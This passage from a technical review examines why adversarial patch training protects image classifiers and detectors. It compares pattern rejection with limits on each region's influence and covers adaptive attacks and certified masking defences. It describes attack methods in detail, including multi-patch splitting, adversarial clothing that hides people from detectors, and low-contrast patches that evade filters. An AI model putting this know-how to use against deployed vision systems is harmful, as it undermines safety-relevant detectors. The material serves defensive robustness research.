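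Splitting a patch into pieces weakens a cap more than it weakens rejection of the pattern. In the example of the dog and the toaster, a patch that reaches 4 positions adds 1.22 to the toaster's score under a cap of 15, too little to beat the dog's 3.27. If the attacker cuts the patch into four pieces and puts each where four grid cells meet, the pieces reach 16 positions and can add 16 × 15 / 49 = 4.90. The network then answers "toaster", although the pieces cover no more of the image than the whole patch did. If the network instead rejects the pattern and gives every piece a local logit of 5, the pieces add only 1.63 and the answer stays "dog".

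Harmless occlusion, such as a plain grey square in front of the dog, is the best test of whether a network uses wider evidence. Covering 10 of the dog's 20 positions halves the dog score to 1.63, but a network that draws on 31 positions still scores 3.43. A cap or the rejection of patch-like patterns makes little difference here, since a grey square hardly supports any wrong class.

### Textures from noise and from photographs

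Metzen and colleagues also reported their Tiny ImageNet results separately for universal patches started from random pixels, patches started from photographs, and smooth patterns. The table gives the remaining accuracy for each.

| Patches in training | Attack from noise | Attack from photographs | Smooth patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| Image-specific | 6% | 7% | 12% |
| One patch per batch of 128 images | 7% | 7% | 12% |
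| One patch, updated alongside the weights | 41% | 9% | 15% |
| Pool of 1,000 patches, started from noise | 56% | 32% | 26% |
| Pool of 1,000 patches, started from photographs | 56% | 55% | 53% |

Training on one evolving patch gave 41% accuracy against patches that started from noise, but only 9% against patches that started from photographs. If the network had limited what any region could add, the starting pattern shouldn't have mattered this much. Nor does the network seem to have learned to reject patterns that grow out of noise, since a patch carried through training also started from random pixels and reduced accuracy to 12%. Such patches had apparently become harder to find but could still do harm, as with the one-step version of the pool.

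The network trained with the pool that started from noise is better evidence of pattern rejection. Its accuracy was 52% against patches carried through training and a similar 56% against patches from new searches that started from noise, so it seems to have resisted that kind of patch. Its accuracy was 24 points lower against patches from photographs and 30 points lower against smooth ones. All these tests used patches with the same size, shape and range of positions, so the network's resistance must have depended on their patterns.

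When the pool started from photographs, the resulting network was as accurate against patches that started from noise as the network trained on such patches, even though it had never seen them in training. This could mean that it limited each region's influence and used evidence from more of the image, but it could also mean that it had learned to reject a broader range of patterns. The pool started from 1,000 shrunken photographs, five for each class, which together must contain smooth areas, sharp edges and many textures, so few patterns may have been left unfamiliar. The network might also have learned to discount anything inside a sharp-edged square of the usual size, which these tests couldn't detect.

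The patches that still worked on the traffic-light detector often came to resemble traffic lights, and the detector reported lights on or near them. This suggests that the detector had mostly stopped responding to strange patterns but still responded to realistic ones, which a cap on the influence of single regions wouldn't explain by itself. Detection is a special case, though, because a detector should report even a small traffic light anywhere in the image and so can't limit that influence as strictly as a classifier that gives one label to the whole image.

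### One patch or several

Cosgrove and colleagues varied both the kind and the number of patches. They compared an ordinary VGG-16, a VGG-16 trained with Rao and colleagues' method, and a compositional network, which has an explicit model of things that block the view of an object. They used two attacks, neither of which needs the network's gradients:

- Texture PatchAttack makes a dictionary of textures, each optimised to produce a certain class. For every image, it trains a small network to choose a texture, a piece to cut out of it and a position.
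- Sparse-RS uses random search to set the position and the individual pixels of a patch for one image.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded on PASCAL3D+ object photographs that the network had classified correctly. In every row, the patches together covered up to 10% of the image.

| Attack | Ordinary VGG-16 | Patch-trained VGG-16 | Compositional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One texture patch | 91.6% | 34.2% | 7.8% |
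| Four texture patches | 95.4% | 79.5% | 24.9% |
| Eight texture patches | 94.1% | 95.7% | 49.2% |
| One pixel-by-pixel patch | 99.6% | 75.4% | 18.0% |
| One texture patch, chosen wrong class | 52.6% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| Four texture patches, chosen wrong class | 88.0% | 53.3% | 8.2% |
| One pixel-by-pixel patch, chosen wrong class | 84.7% | 33.5% | 5.8% |

The results for single patches are evidence against a simple form of pattern rejection. The network was trained on patches whose pixels the algorithm had set one by one for a single image. Sparse-RS makes patches in a similar way, whereas the dictionary textures are made for a class and then cut to fit. If the network had only learned to reject patterns like those in training, training should have protected it more against Sparse-RS than against the dictionary textures. Instead, training reduced the success of single texture patches by 57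 points and that of Sparse-RS patches by only 24.

However, the texture attack ran for 40 learning iterations per image and Sparse-RS for 10,000 steps, so a longer texture search might have closed much of the gap. Cosgrove and colleagues made a separate dictionary for each dataset, which suggests that every network faced the same textures and that none were made specifically for the patch-trained one. Random search may also produce patterns quite unlike those from gradient ascent, in which case both attacks used unfamiliar textures. The drop from 91.6% to 34.2% still shows that training helped against textures made in a different way, but the comparison with Sparse-RS is weak evidence about why it helped.

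Splitting a single patch into four with the same total area more than doubled the attack's success on the patch-trained network, and with eight patches the training gave no protection. A limit on each position's influence would produce this pattern, because separate patches can touch more positions. On a 224-pixel photograph with a 7 by 7 grid, a single square with 10% of the pixels touches 9 to 16 positions, while eight squares with the same total area can touch 32. But a network that relies on evidence from more of the image could also fail, because smaller patches can hide several important parts of an object at once, such as both wheels of a car.

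Hiding parts of a car rarely makes a network classify it as one particular other object. In the targeted attacks, four patches produced the chosen wrong class on 53.3% of the images, compared with 8.6% for one patch, so splitting the patch must also have increased support for that class. Pattern rejection could explain this only if the network failed to reject the smaller patches, which is possible because Rao and colleagues' method puts only one patch on each image.

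### A network that models occluders

The compositional network uses the earlier convolutional layers of VGG-16, but replaces the layers that turn features into class scores. For each class, it has a probability model of which features to expect at each position of the feature map. It also has an occluder model, which Cosgrove and colleagues built from features of random photographs that contained none of the objects. Leaving out some details, the score of class $y$ is

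$$\log p(h \mid y) = \sum_i \max\big\{\log p_{y,i}(h_i),\ \log q(h_i)\big\},$$

where $p_{y,i}$ is the model of class $y$ at position $i$ and $q$ is the occluder model. At each position, whichever model fits the features better counts.

The occluder model $q$ is the same for all classes, so a position that fits it best adds the same amount to every class's score and can't change which class wins. The network also scales each feature vector to length 1, so a patch gains nothing from producing very large features. A patch can still support a wrong class by looking like a part of that class in the right place, but this is harder than producing large features anywhere. In one of the attacks, the patches looked like wheels, and the network still treated them as occluders.

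This design combines a limit on each region with a kind of rejection. It discounts whatever doesn't fit the object, without needing examples of adversarial patches. Its success doesn't show that an ordinary network learns to do the same from patch training, and the results with four patches suggest that VGG-16 did not. Those attacks succeeded on 79.5% of images against the patch-trained VGG-16 and 24.9% against the compositional network.

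On German traffic signs, where the patches covered only 1% of the image, the compositional network lost much more clean accuracy. It classified 61.7% of the signs correctly, compared with 95.5% for the patch-trained VGG-16, because its features didn't distinguish well between speed limits that differ only in their digits. The texture attack succeeded on 23.7% of the compositional network's correct answers and Sparse-RS on 43.9%, compared with almost 80% for each attack on the patch-trained network. Cosgrove and colleagues then made the features more specific to each class and used the compositional network only when an ordinary one was less than 95% confident. This raised accuracy to 93.0%, but it also raised the attacks' success rates to 64.4% and 75.8%.

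### Eyeglass frames and stickers

Wu and colleagues tested whether training on rectangles protects against patches of other shapes. For faces, they used eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the photograph and optimised the colours for up to 300 steps against each network. The networks trained on rectangles remained much more accurate than the alternatives. Training against faint changes to the whole image left accuracy below 40% under strong attacks. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer, left accuracy below 20%. Training with 100 by 50 rectangles worked about as well as training with 70 by 70 squares if the search for each training patch took enough steps.

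These results make it unlikely that the face networks relied on a rectangular outline to discount patches. They are weaker evidence against reliance on texture, because gradient ascent made the patterns in both the frames and the training rectangles. The frames were also in a familiar position, since many training rectangles had landed on the eyes.

In the traffic-sign test, the attacker placed stickers on stop signs. After 1,000 optimisation steps, an ordinary network classified 25% of the signs correctly, while the 16 networks trained on rectangles classified 71% to 90.5% correctly. But the stickers are also small rectangles, so this test mostly changes the number of patches rather than their shape.

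The sticker results seem to contradict those of Cosgrove and colleagues, whose patch-trained network did badly against several patches at once. A likely reason is that the stickers had fixed positions, while the texture attacker could choose four positions for every photograph. The sticker attack was also weaker against the ordinary network, which still recognised a quarter of the signs. Training on single patches may therefore help against several patches when the attacker can't choose the best place for each one.

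Wu and colleagues also varied the size of universal patches on traffic signs. A network trained on squares that covered about 5% of the image classified 90.7% of the signs correctly when the patch was the same size, compared with 75.9% for an ordinary network. With a patch five times as large, the figures were 58.7% and 22.5%. A limit on each position would produce a gradual decline like this, because a larger patch reaches more positions. But a patch that covers a quarter of the image also hides much of the sign, so all three explanations predict some decline.

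### Clothing that hides a person

Two studies from 2025 and 2026 tested detectors against clothing with adversarial patterns. Such clothing covers most of a person, so it differs from the training patches in size, shape and texture. Both studies report average precision, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, and count a detection only if the predicted box overlaps the true one well enough. Because both studies tested detectors, their results apply only indirectly to classifiers.

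In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with patches and two clothing patterns. AdvTexture repeats a bright pattern over the whole garment, and AdvCaT looks like camouflage. The middle row of the table is for an earlier training method whose general approach *PBCAT* follows.

| Training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
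| Square patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint changes to the whole image | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and faint changes | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Sensitive parts of patches and faint changes | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone hardly helped against clothing, but it didn't help against patches either, so this result doesn't show that protection failed to carry over from patches to clothing.

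The two middle combinations are more informative. Adding square patches to the faint changes raised the score against patches from 56.1 to 72.8, but lowered the scores against both kinds of clothing. Some of what the detector learned from the squares was probably specific to small, separate patches. The comparison isn't exact, because the two detectors may differ in more than the square patches.

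In the last row, Li and colleagues divided each patch into 64 small squares and kept the half where the loss was most sensitive to the pixels. This more than doubled the score against clothing. In a separate comparison, they report 63.3 instead of 60.2 for AdvTexture. Breaking up the square can't be the only reason for the gain, because keeping a random half gave 14.2 against AdvTexture and 47.0 against AdvCaT. Enlarging the patches didn't produce the same gain either, and very large ones made the detector less robust even against patches.

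A limit on each region's influence can't explain much of the protection against adversarial clothing, because the pattern covers most of the regions that show the person. The detector must either respond less to the pattern or find enough evidence in the face, hands, body outline and surroundings, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### An explicit filter for patch-like patterns

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, built pattern rejection as a separate step before the detector. They had found that adversarial patches and clothing usually have much stronger contrast between neighbouring areas than ordinary parts of photographs. Their filter converts the image to grey and measures this contrast in every 2 by 2 block. For pixel values $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$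 in the bottom row, the contrast is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(b+d-a-c)^2 + (c+d-a-b)^2 + (a+d-b-c)^2}.$$

The three terms compare right with left, bottom with top, and one diagonal with the other. The filter then repeats these comparisons at coarser scales and blurs every region where the smoothed contrast exceeds a threshold. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.17 at the finest scale and doubles at each coarser scale.

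On an ordinary Faster R-CNN, the filter raised average precision under a patch attack from 37.0 to 71.7, even though the attacker optimised the patch with the filter in place. Average precision fell to 58.8 when Zhang and colleagues restricted the patch to a band of greys only 0.17 wide. The contrast within such a patch can't exceed the threshold at any scale, so the filter mostly leaves it unchanged. The filter also gave little protection against adversarial clothing, with scores of 15.9 for AdvTexture and 4.7 for AdvCaT. A defence that rejects patterns should fail in this way, because the attacker can find patterns without the property it detects.

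The filter worked much better with a detector trained against faint changes to the whole image. Together they scored 88.0 against patches, 70.1 against AdvTexture and 54.6 against AdvCaT. Without the filter, the same detector scored 55.5, 29.1 and 39.6. Training made low-contrast patterns less effective, so the attacker had to use stronger contrast, which the filter could find.

A smaller test used universal patches covering 10% of the pixels and a ResNet-50 classifier that was also trained against faint changes. The patches failed to produce their target class on 16% to 76% of ImageNet images, depending on the target. Adding the filter raised this to between 79% and nearly 100%. The classifier may still have misclassified some of these images as something else.

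Neither the detectors nor the classifier in this study was trained on patches, so the results don't show that patch training produces a similar filter inside a network. But the low-contrast attack would be a useful test for patch-trained classifiers. A classifier that resists ordinary patches but fails against low-contrast ones has probably learned to reject strong contrast.

### Limiting influence directly

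A defence from 2021 builds a limit on each region into the network itself. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, started from the observation that a patch produces feature vectors with very large norms, or lengths, near its own position. They explain this by the averaging at the end of the network. Write $h_i$ for the clean features at position $i$ and $h_i^*$ for the change that the patch causes. If both point in the most effective directions, the patch can win only if

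$$\sqrt{2}\,\sum_i \lVert h_i^* \rVert > \sum_i \lVert h_i \rVert .$$

If the patch changed only 4 of 49 positions, its changes there would need an average norm of at least 8.7 times the average clean norm. Overlapping receptive fields spread the effect over more positions, so Yu and colleagues estimated that the largest change must be at least 2.2 times the average clean norm. On ResNet-50, 99.2% of the attacked images reached this threshold. The ratio grew with depth, from about 1.1 in an early block of layers to 3.4 in the last.

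Their defence shortens long feature vectors after each block of layers:

$$h_i \leftarrow \frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\,\min\big(\lVert h_i\rVert,\ \alpha\,\overline{\lVert h\rVert}\big),$$

where $\overline{\lVert h\rVert}$ is the average norm over all positions and $\alpha$ is usually between 1.0 and 1.2. For example, suppose that 45 positions have a norm of 1 and the patch gives the other 4 a norm of 10. The average is 1.73, so with $\alpha = 1.1$ the ceiling is 1.91. The patch's share of the total norm falls from 47% to 15%. The ceiling applies to every pattern, but the patch raises it slightly by increasing the average.

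On ImageNet, universal patches covering 5% of the pixels reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.3%. With clipping, the network correctly classified 59.6% of the attacked images and 73.3% of the clean ones, even though the attacker optimised the patches against the clipped network. Yu and colleagues only passed the training images through the clipped network again to adjust the statistics it uses to rescale features, and did not train it on patches.

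Stretching the patch made clipping slightly less effective, as the limited-influence explanation predicts. In separate tests, accuracy was 58.3% with a square patch, 58.1% with a patch twice as wide as it was high, and 55.4% with one four times as wide as it was high. If a patch-trained network's accuracy dropped much more than this for long patches, that would suggest the network relies on the square outline.

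Clipping imposes a direct limit that can provide a lot of robustness with a modest loss of clean accuracy, but this doesn't show that patch training causes a network to learn a similar limit. The most useful results on that question are from CIFAR-10, where Yu and colleagues combined clipping with Wu and colleagues' training in a 110-layer network.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with universal patches |
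|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 28.1% |
| Patch training | 93.4% | 46.9% |
| Clipping | 92.7% | 54.7% |
| Both | 91.9% | 68.0% |

Clipping feature norms improved the patch-trained network by 21 points, so patch training probably hadn't already limited those norms, and large features must still have caused many of the network's errors. Patch training also improved the clipped network by 13 points, so it must have taught the network something that clipping doesn't provide.

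The error rates suggest that the two defences work largely independently. Clipping alone cut the share of misclassified images by 37%, from 71.9% to 45.3%, and adding it to the patch-trained network cut that network's errors by 40%. However, these results come from only one small dataset, and a stronger search during training might have taught the network a stricter limit.

Clipping features stops helping when an adversarial pattern covers most of the person, because the clipped features still come mostly from the pattern. In *PBCAT*, clipping raised Faster R-CNN's average precision under patch attack from 37.3 to 53.0, but it left average precision at only about 6 against either kind of adversarial clothing.

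### How well the explanations fit

Rejection of patch-like patterns best explains the results where the training patches were alike, such as the large differences between textures in the Tiny ImageNet network trained on a pool of patches that started from noise. It explains the results less well where training used varied patches or a thorough search. The network trained on patches from photographs also resisted patches from noise, and Wu and colleagues' networks resisted frames. A broader form of rejection could still explain this resistance, because no test combined a new texture, a new shape and a full search against the trained network.

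A limit on how much each region can influence the output explains why protection weakens as the attacker adds or enlarges patches, and why it can carry over to new textures. But the learned limit is probably loose, because clipping still helped a patch-trained network a great deal, and eight small patches removed all the protection in VGG-16. Measuring feature norms at the patch in trained networks, before and after splitting the patch, would test this explanation more directly than success rates do.

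The idea that patch training makes a network use more of the scene has the least direct support. Studies of patch training seem to report accuracy under attack but not under harmless occlusion, and training on random pixels gave little protection on natural images. The robust Tiny ImageNet network copes well with missing pixels. Its accuracy fell only from 59% to 53% under the strongest attack, and the attacker could have used a grey square as the patch, so a grey square of that size would probably lower its accuracy by no more than about six points. But an ordinary network might lose just as little to a grey square. Testing both networks with the same squares would show whether training had made the robust one use more of the scene.

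## How much robustness survives adaptive attacks

A patch-trained network's measured accuracy depends as much on the attack as on the network. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the patch against the defended model. Such attacks often succeed against models that resist ready-made patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that one defence, PAD, remained robust against adaptive attacks, while another, SAC, was easy to bypass.

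### What an adaptive test needs

Adversarial patch training changes only the network's weights, so an attacker with a copy of the trained network can compute exact gradients through the whole defence. An adaptive test should use those gradients to make its patches, because patches made on the network before adversarial training exploit weaknesses that the training may have removed.

Gradient ascent may stop well short of the most damaging patch, so the search has to run for many steps and from several different starting patches, including photographs and smooth patterns as well as random pixels. It must also cover different patch positions.

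A gradient-based attack can miss a harmful patch because the gradients have rounded to zero. If the score for "dog" is more than about 100 above every other class's score, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to zero. The derivatives of the loss depend on these probabilities, so they become zero too, and the search can't move. An attack that just tries changes and keeps the ones that help can expose this problem, because it needs no gradients.

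The table shows how four studies of patch-trained classifiers compare on these points.

| | Rao and colleagues | Metzen and colleagues | Gittings and colleagues | Cosgrove and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients from the trained network | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longest search | 1,000 steps, 3 starts | 2,500 steps, 21 settings | 1,000 steps, 5 restarts | 10,000 random changes |
| Position chosen for each image | Yes | No | No | Yes |
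| Varied starting patterns | No | Yes | Two attack methods | Dictionary of textures |
| Gradient-free attack | No | Yes | No | Yes |

None of them meets every condition, so each probably overstates robustness somewhat.

### Error rises with the attacker's effort

Rao and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of how much attack effort matters. They attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with patches at random positions, using three starts per image and between 10 and 1,000 steps per start. The table gives the robust test error.

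| Patches in training | 10 steps | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Random pixels, random position | 54.7% | 76.1% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| Optimised pixels, fixed position | 31.2% | 33.7% | 35.3% | 43.3% | 63.8% | 73.9% |
| Optimised pixels, random position | 16.4% | 16.7% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 37.9% | 57.2% |

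On the last network, the error seemed to settle just below 17% with attacks of 10, 25 and 50 steps, but it reached 57.2% at 1,000 steps. A tester who stopped at 50 steps might have concluded that longer attacks add nothing. The error rose by 19 points between 500 and 1,000 steps, so it had probably not levelled off even at 1,000.

The training may explain the flat stretch. This network was trained on patches found by 25-step searches, so it became good at withstanding the patches that a short search from random pixels tends to find. Harmful patches still existed, but finding them took many more steps. Error rose steeply within the first 50 steps for the network trained on random pixels instead of optimised patches.

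More starts also raised the error. For the random-position network, going from 3 starts to 30, with 100 steps each, raised it from 18.1% to 33.0%. Three starts of 1,000 steps use the same 3,000 steps per image but gave an error of 57.2%, so longer searches were much more effective against this network than more starts. Against the fixed-position network, the two attacks were nearly equal, at 71.2% and 73.9%. Restarts may have helped more there because each one tries another position, and this network was weak away from the corner used in training.

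Adding the 30 short searches to the three long ones raised the random-position network's error only slightly further, from 57.2% to 60.9%.

Searching over positions matters most when the attack is otherwise weak. The next table compares a light attack (50 steps and 3 starts) with the full attack.

| Patches in training | Light attack, random position | Light attack, full location optimisation | Full attack, full location optimisation |
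|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 16.8% | 25.7% | 63.3% |
| One random direction tried per iteration | 18.4% | 26.0% | 62.8% |
| Full location optimisation | 14.2% | 24.4% | 45.1% |

Moving the patch added about 8 to 10 points to the light attack but only 2.4 points to the full attack on the random-position network.

The light attack also hid the difference between the training methods. It left the three networks within two points of each other, while the full attack left the best about 18 points ahead of the others. A weak test can therefore mislead a developer about which defence to choose, as well as about how robust it is. Even the best network misclassified 8.8% of unaltered images. The light attack made it misclassify about one in six of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly, and the full attack two in five.

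Rao and colleagues also used the full attack on an earlier defence with promising reported results. This defence filters each image with a sparse Fourier transform, which keeps only the strongest frequencies. Its robust test error was 96.7% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on the traffic signs, and a version that filters the image in blocks did only a little better.

### Patches made on the defended network

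Gittings and colleagues measured how much it matters which network the attacker uses to make the patch. They used Brown and colleagues' method to make universal patches on the original network and on the same network after Vax-a-Net training. They then placed both kinds on test images, at random positions and with small random rotations, and ran the images through the Vax-a-Net-trained network. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that this network classified correctly.

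| Network | 10% of image, made on original | 10% of image, made on trained | 25% of image, made on original | 25% of image, made on trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 64.2% | 41.0% | 49.5% | 14.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 68.4% | 51.3% | 54.1% | 23.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 75.0% | 60.7% | 64.2% | 35.0% |

Without the training, VGG-19 classified 4.1% of the images correctly with the smaller patches and 0.6% with the larger ones, so the training helped in every case. But reusing old patches in the evaluation would have greatly overstated VGG-19's robustness. With patches over a quarter of the image, the measured accuracy would have been more than three times the accuracy against new patches.

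The old patches may have done little more than hide part of the image. VGG-19 classified 69.2% of clean images correctly before the training and about as many afterward, so the smaller old patches lowered its accuracy by only about 5 points. Patches made on the trained network lowered it by another 23 points. Occlusion alone can't explain that further drop, because both kinds of patch covered the same share of the image.

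A second attack method gave nearly the same results. It produces the patch with an untrained image-generating network, which favours patterns like those in natural images. With patches made on the trained network, VGG-19 classified 42.2% of the images correctly for the smaller size and 15.4% for the larger.

These numbers probably still overstate the defence's robustness. The attacker optimised each patch for one target class, but any wrong answer lowers accuracy. With the smaller patches, VGG-19 misclassified 59.0% of the images and gave the target class on only 5.3%. An attack that aimed for any error could have lowered accuracy further. Patches covering a quarter of the image produced their target class on 38.5% of the images, so the training had not removed the attacker's ability to choose the answer.

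The test patches also targeted the same ten classes as the training patches, although an attacker could choose any of ImageNet's 1,000. Gittings and colleagues trained other networks against patches targeting different numbers of classes, from 1 to 50, and found that accuracy under attack stayed about the same. This is only mildly reassuring, because they did not separately report results for patches targeting classes absent from training.

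They conclude that the training made the network robust and didn't merely hide its gradients. The results partly support this, because patches made with the trained network's gradients worked much better than the old ones, which shouldn't happen if those gradients were useless. However, gradients that are informative enough to produce a better patch can still lead the search away from the most damaging one.

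The two filters that Gittings and colleagues tested on VGG-19 kept 23.2% and 12.0% accuracy with the smaller patches. Those patches were made using only the original network, because an attacker can't easily compute gradients through the filters, so the fair comparison is with the trained network's 64.2%, not its 41.0%. With the larger patches, the trained network's 14.7% hardly exceeds the better filter's 13.6%, but the filter's test was easier.

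### The printed patch

Gittings and colleagues also made a patch targeting the class "potpie", placed it on or beside objects from 47 classes and took 126 photographs with a phone. The original network classified 84 of them as "potpie" and 9 correctly. The network trained against patches classified 5 as "potpie" and 71 correctly.

The reported fall in attack success, from 90.3% to 6.6%, excludes every photograph on which the network gave a wrong answer other than "potpie". Across all 126 photographs, the patch produced "potpie" on 67% before training and 4% after, while the share of correct answers rose from 7% to 56%.

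The paper describes the patch only as one made to attack "a VGG network". Both networks classified the same photographs, so there was a single patch, and its success against the original network suggests that it was made to attack that network. If so, the physical test corresponds to the easier digital one. It shows that the protection carries over to printing, lighting and a real camera, but a printed patch made to attack the trained network would probably have succeeded more often.

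### Many searches for one universal patch

Metzen and colleagues tested their networks against universal patches more thoroughly than the other studies did. They ran three kinds of search with 21 settings each, for a total of 63 searches and about ten million image passes per trained network. The step size shrank to a hundredth of its starting value during each search so that the patch could change a lot at first and then settle.

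The search for smooth patterns converts the patch into frequencies, removes the high ones and converts it back. It sometimes found more damaging patches than the unrestricted search, as with the pool that started from noise, even though the unrestricted search could in principle have found the same ones. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the restriction makes the optimisation better behaved, so the search gets stuck less often.

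The researchers used the patch carried through training, which can reveal weaknesses that new searches miss, and also searched for a patch from new random pixels every five epochs. They excluded the patches stored in the pool because testing with patches from training could have biased the result.

The gradient-free check was Patch-RS, the patch version of Sparse-RS. The table compares accuracy under Patch-RS with accuracy under the strongest of the other attacks.

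| Patches in training | Patch-RS | Strongest gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2% |
| Image-specific | 22.9% | 6% |
| One patch per batch of 128 images | 25.5% | 6% |
| One patch, updated alongside the weights | 26.7% | 9% |
| Pool of 1,000 patches | 56.9% | 53% |

If training with the pool had only made the network's gradients misleading, Patch-RS should have found patches that were more harmful than those found by gradient ascent. Its patches were less harmful, both for this network and for all the others. But Patch-RS alone would have been a poor test, because it makes the three less robust training methods look about three to four times as accurate as they are.

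Newer gradient-free attacks are also stronger than Patch-RS, at least on ordinary networks. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) covered about 2% of each image with thin coloured rectangles and moved or recoloured them until the network's classification changed. With up to 10,000 tries, this succeeded on 98.4% of ImageNet photographs against ResNet-50, compared with 93.6% for Patch-RS. When the attacker had to produce a chosen wrong class, the success rates were 43.0% for STROKE and 20.0% for Patch-RS. The comparison isn't quite even, because STROKE's rectangles can lie far apart instead of forming a single patch. It still suggests that the failure of Patch-RS against an adversarially trained network is fairly weak evidence of robustness.

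The largest gap in this evaluation is that Metzen and colleagues placed each patch at random, so their 53% figure is an average over positions. An attacker with a sticker can choose the position. Kimhi and colleagues found that a ready-made patch succeeded against an ordinary ResNet-50 almost three times as often when placed at the best position for each photograph as when placed at random. How far the pool-trained network's accuracy would fall under the same search is unknown.

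### Larger patches

A network trained with patches of one size may face larger ones. Metzen and colleagues varied the patch size on Tiny ImageNet and found that the pool-trained network was more accurate than the others at every size below 40 by 40 pixels. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels covers 39% of the image, compared with 14% for the patches used in training. The advantage therefore doesn't require the attack patch to be the same size as the training patches, although a patch that covers 39% of the image also hides much of the object.

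Researchers can also test the attack itself by enlarging the patch. A patch that covers nearly the whole image leaves almost nothing to classify, so accuracy should fall close to chance. If it doesn't, the search for an effective patch is failing, and its results at smaller sizes are suspect too.

Limits on where a patch can go can complicate this check. Against an ordinary network, Rao and colleagues' attack succeeded more often as the patch grew, until the success rate levelled off at about 8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR-10, so they used that size. On the traffic signs, the success rate dropped slightly at 11 by 11. The patches had to stay in a border 11 pixels wide, so a patch of that size could move along the border but not across it.

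### Bounds from attacks and bounds from proofs

Because a failed attack doesn't rule out a harmful patch, the accuracy that remains under an attack is only an upper bound on the accuracy against the worst possible patch. A mathematical guarantee gives a bound from the other side. Writing $f$ for the classifier together with any defence around it,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\min_{p,\,l}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(p,x,l)) = y\big]\Big]\ \le\ \text{accuracy under any one attack}.$$

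A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of images that no patch of a given size can make it get wrong. Its accuracy under attack is an upper bound on that share. Stronger attacks lower the bound towards the true value, but the remaining gap is still unknown. For Rao and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, the bound is 54.9%. There is no proof that the true value is above zero, though a value near zero seems unlikely.

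Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, obtained the left-hand side by covering parts of the image before classifying it. Their defence works with any classifier:

1. Cover the image with each mask from a set in turn and classify every result. The masks overlap, so any patch of the assumed size lies completely under at least one of them.
2. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
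3. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the majority, leave its mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the new answers agree with it, return it.
4. If no minority answer passes, return the majority answer.

To certify a clean image, the tester classifies it with every pair of masks. If all the classifications are correct, no single patch of the assumed size can change the output, because one of the masks covers the patch completely. With that mask in place, the patched image is identical to the masked clean image, so the classifier labels it correctly with or without a second mask.

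If all the first-round answers agree, they match this right answer. A wrong minority answer can't pass the third step, because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the right answer. If the majority is wrong, the right answer is in the minority and passes. The argument doesn't depend on the patch's pixels or how the attacker chose them, so it also covers adaptive attacks.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, placed anywhere in the image. *CertMask* (2025), a later certified masking defence, also uses small patches on ImageNet, at most 3% of the pixels. The tests of patch training used much larger patches, up to 25% in those by Gittings and colleagues. Larger patches need larger masks, and a pair of large masks can hide the object altogether.

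A certified defence can depend heavily on the classifier it uses. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) combined PatchCleanser with an ordinary ResNet-50 and could certify only 4.8% of German traffic signs against patches covering 2.4% of the pixels. A sign is certified only if the network classifies it correctly under all 666 combinations of masks, and a mask over the middle can hide the digits of a speed limit. The researchers then trained the network on signs covered with random pairs of the same masks, placed more often near the centre. This raised certified accuracy to 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence in place fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

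Saxena and colleagues also attacked each network with 100-step patches at random positions. With the defence, the retrained network classified 85.7% of the attacked signs correctly. Its accuracy against the worst patch must therefore lie between its certified accuracy of 60.0% and 85.7%, apart from sampling error. For the ordinary network with the same defence, the range is 4.8% to 74.6%, so a low certified accuracy doesn't mean an actual attack will usually succeed. The upper ends of both ranges are probably too high, because the researchers made the patches to fool the classifier alone, not the whole defence.

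The guarantee also requires more computation per image. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser runs the classifier at least 36 times, and up to 666 times when the answers disagree, while a patch-trained network runs once. PatchCleanser accepts any classifier, so the two approaches could be combined. But the certificate depends on how well the classifier works on images with blank masks, so training on optimised patches may add little beyond what training on masked images provides.

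### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fully tested a patch-trained image classifier against adaptive attacks. The closest recent results are for object detectors, including those in *PBCAT* and *IPG*. The *IPG* detector missed almost as many objects with new patches after training as it did before.

Saxena and colleagues also attacked their classifiers without PatchCleanser, but those networks had been trained on blank masks rather than adversarial patches. Under the 100-step attack, training on masks raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.6% to 80.7% but lowered a small five-layer network's accuracy from 76.1% to 70.0%. As with random pixels on CIFAR-10, training with parts of the image missing did not reliably protect against optimised patches.

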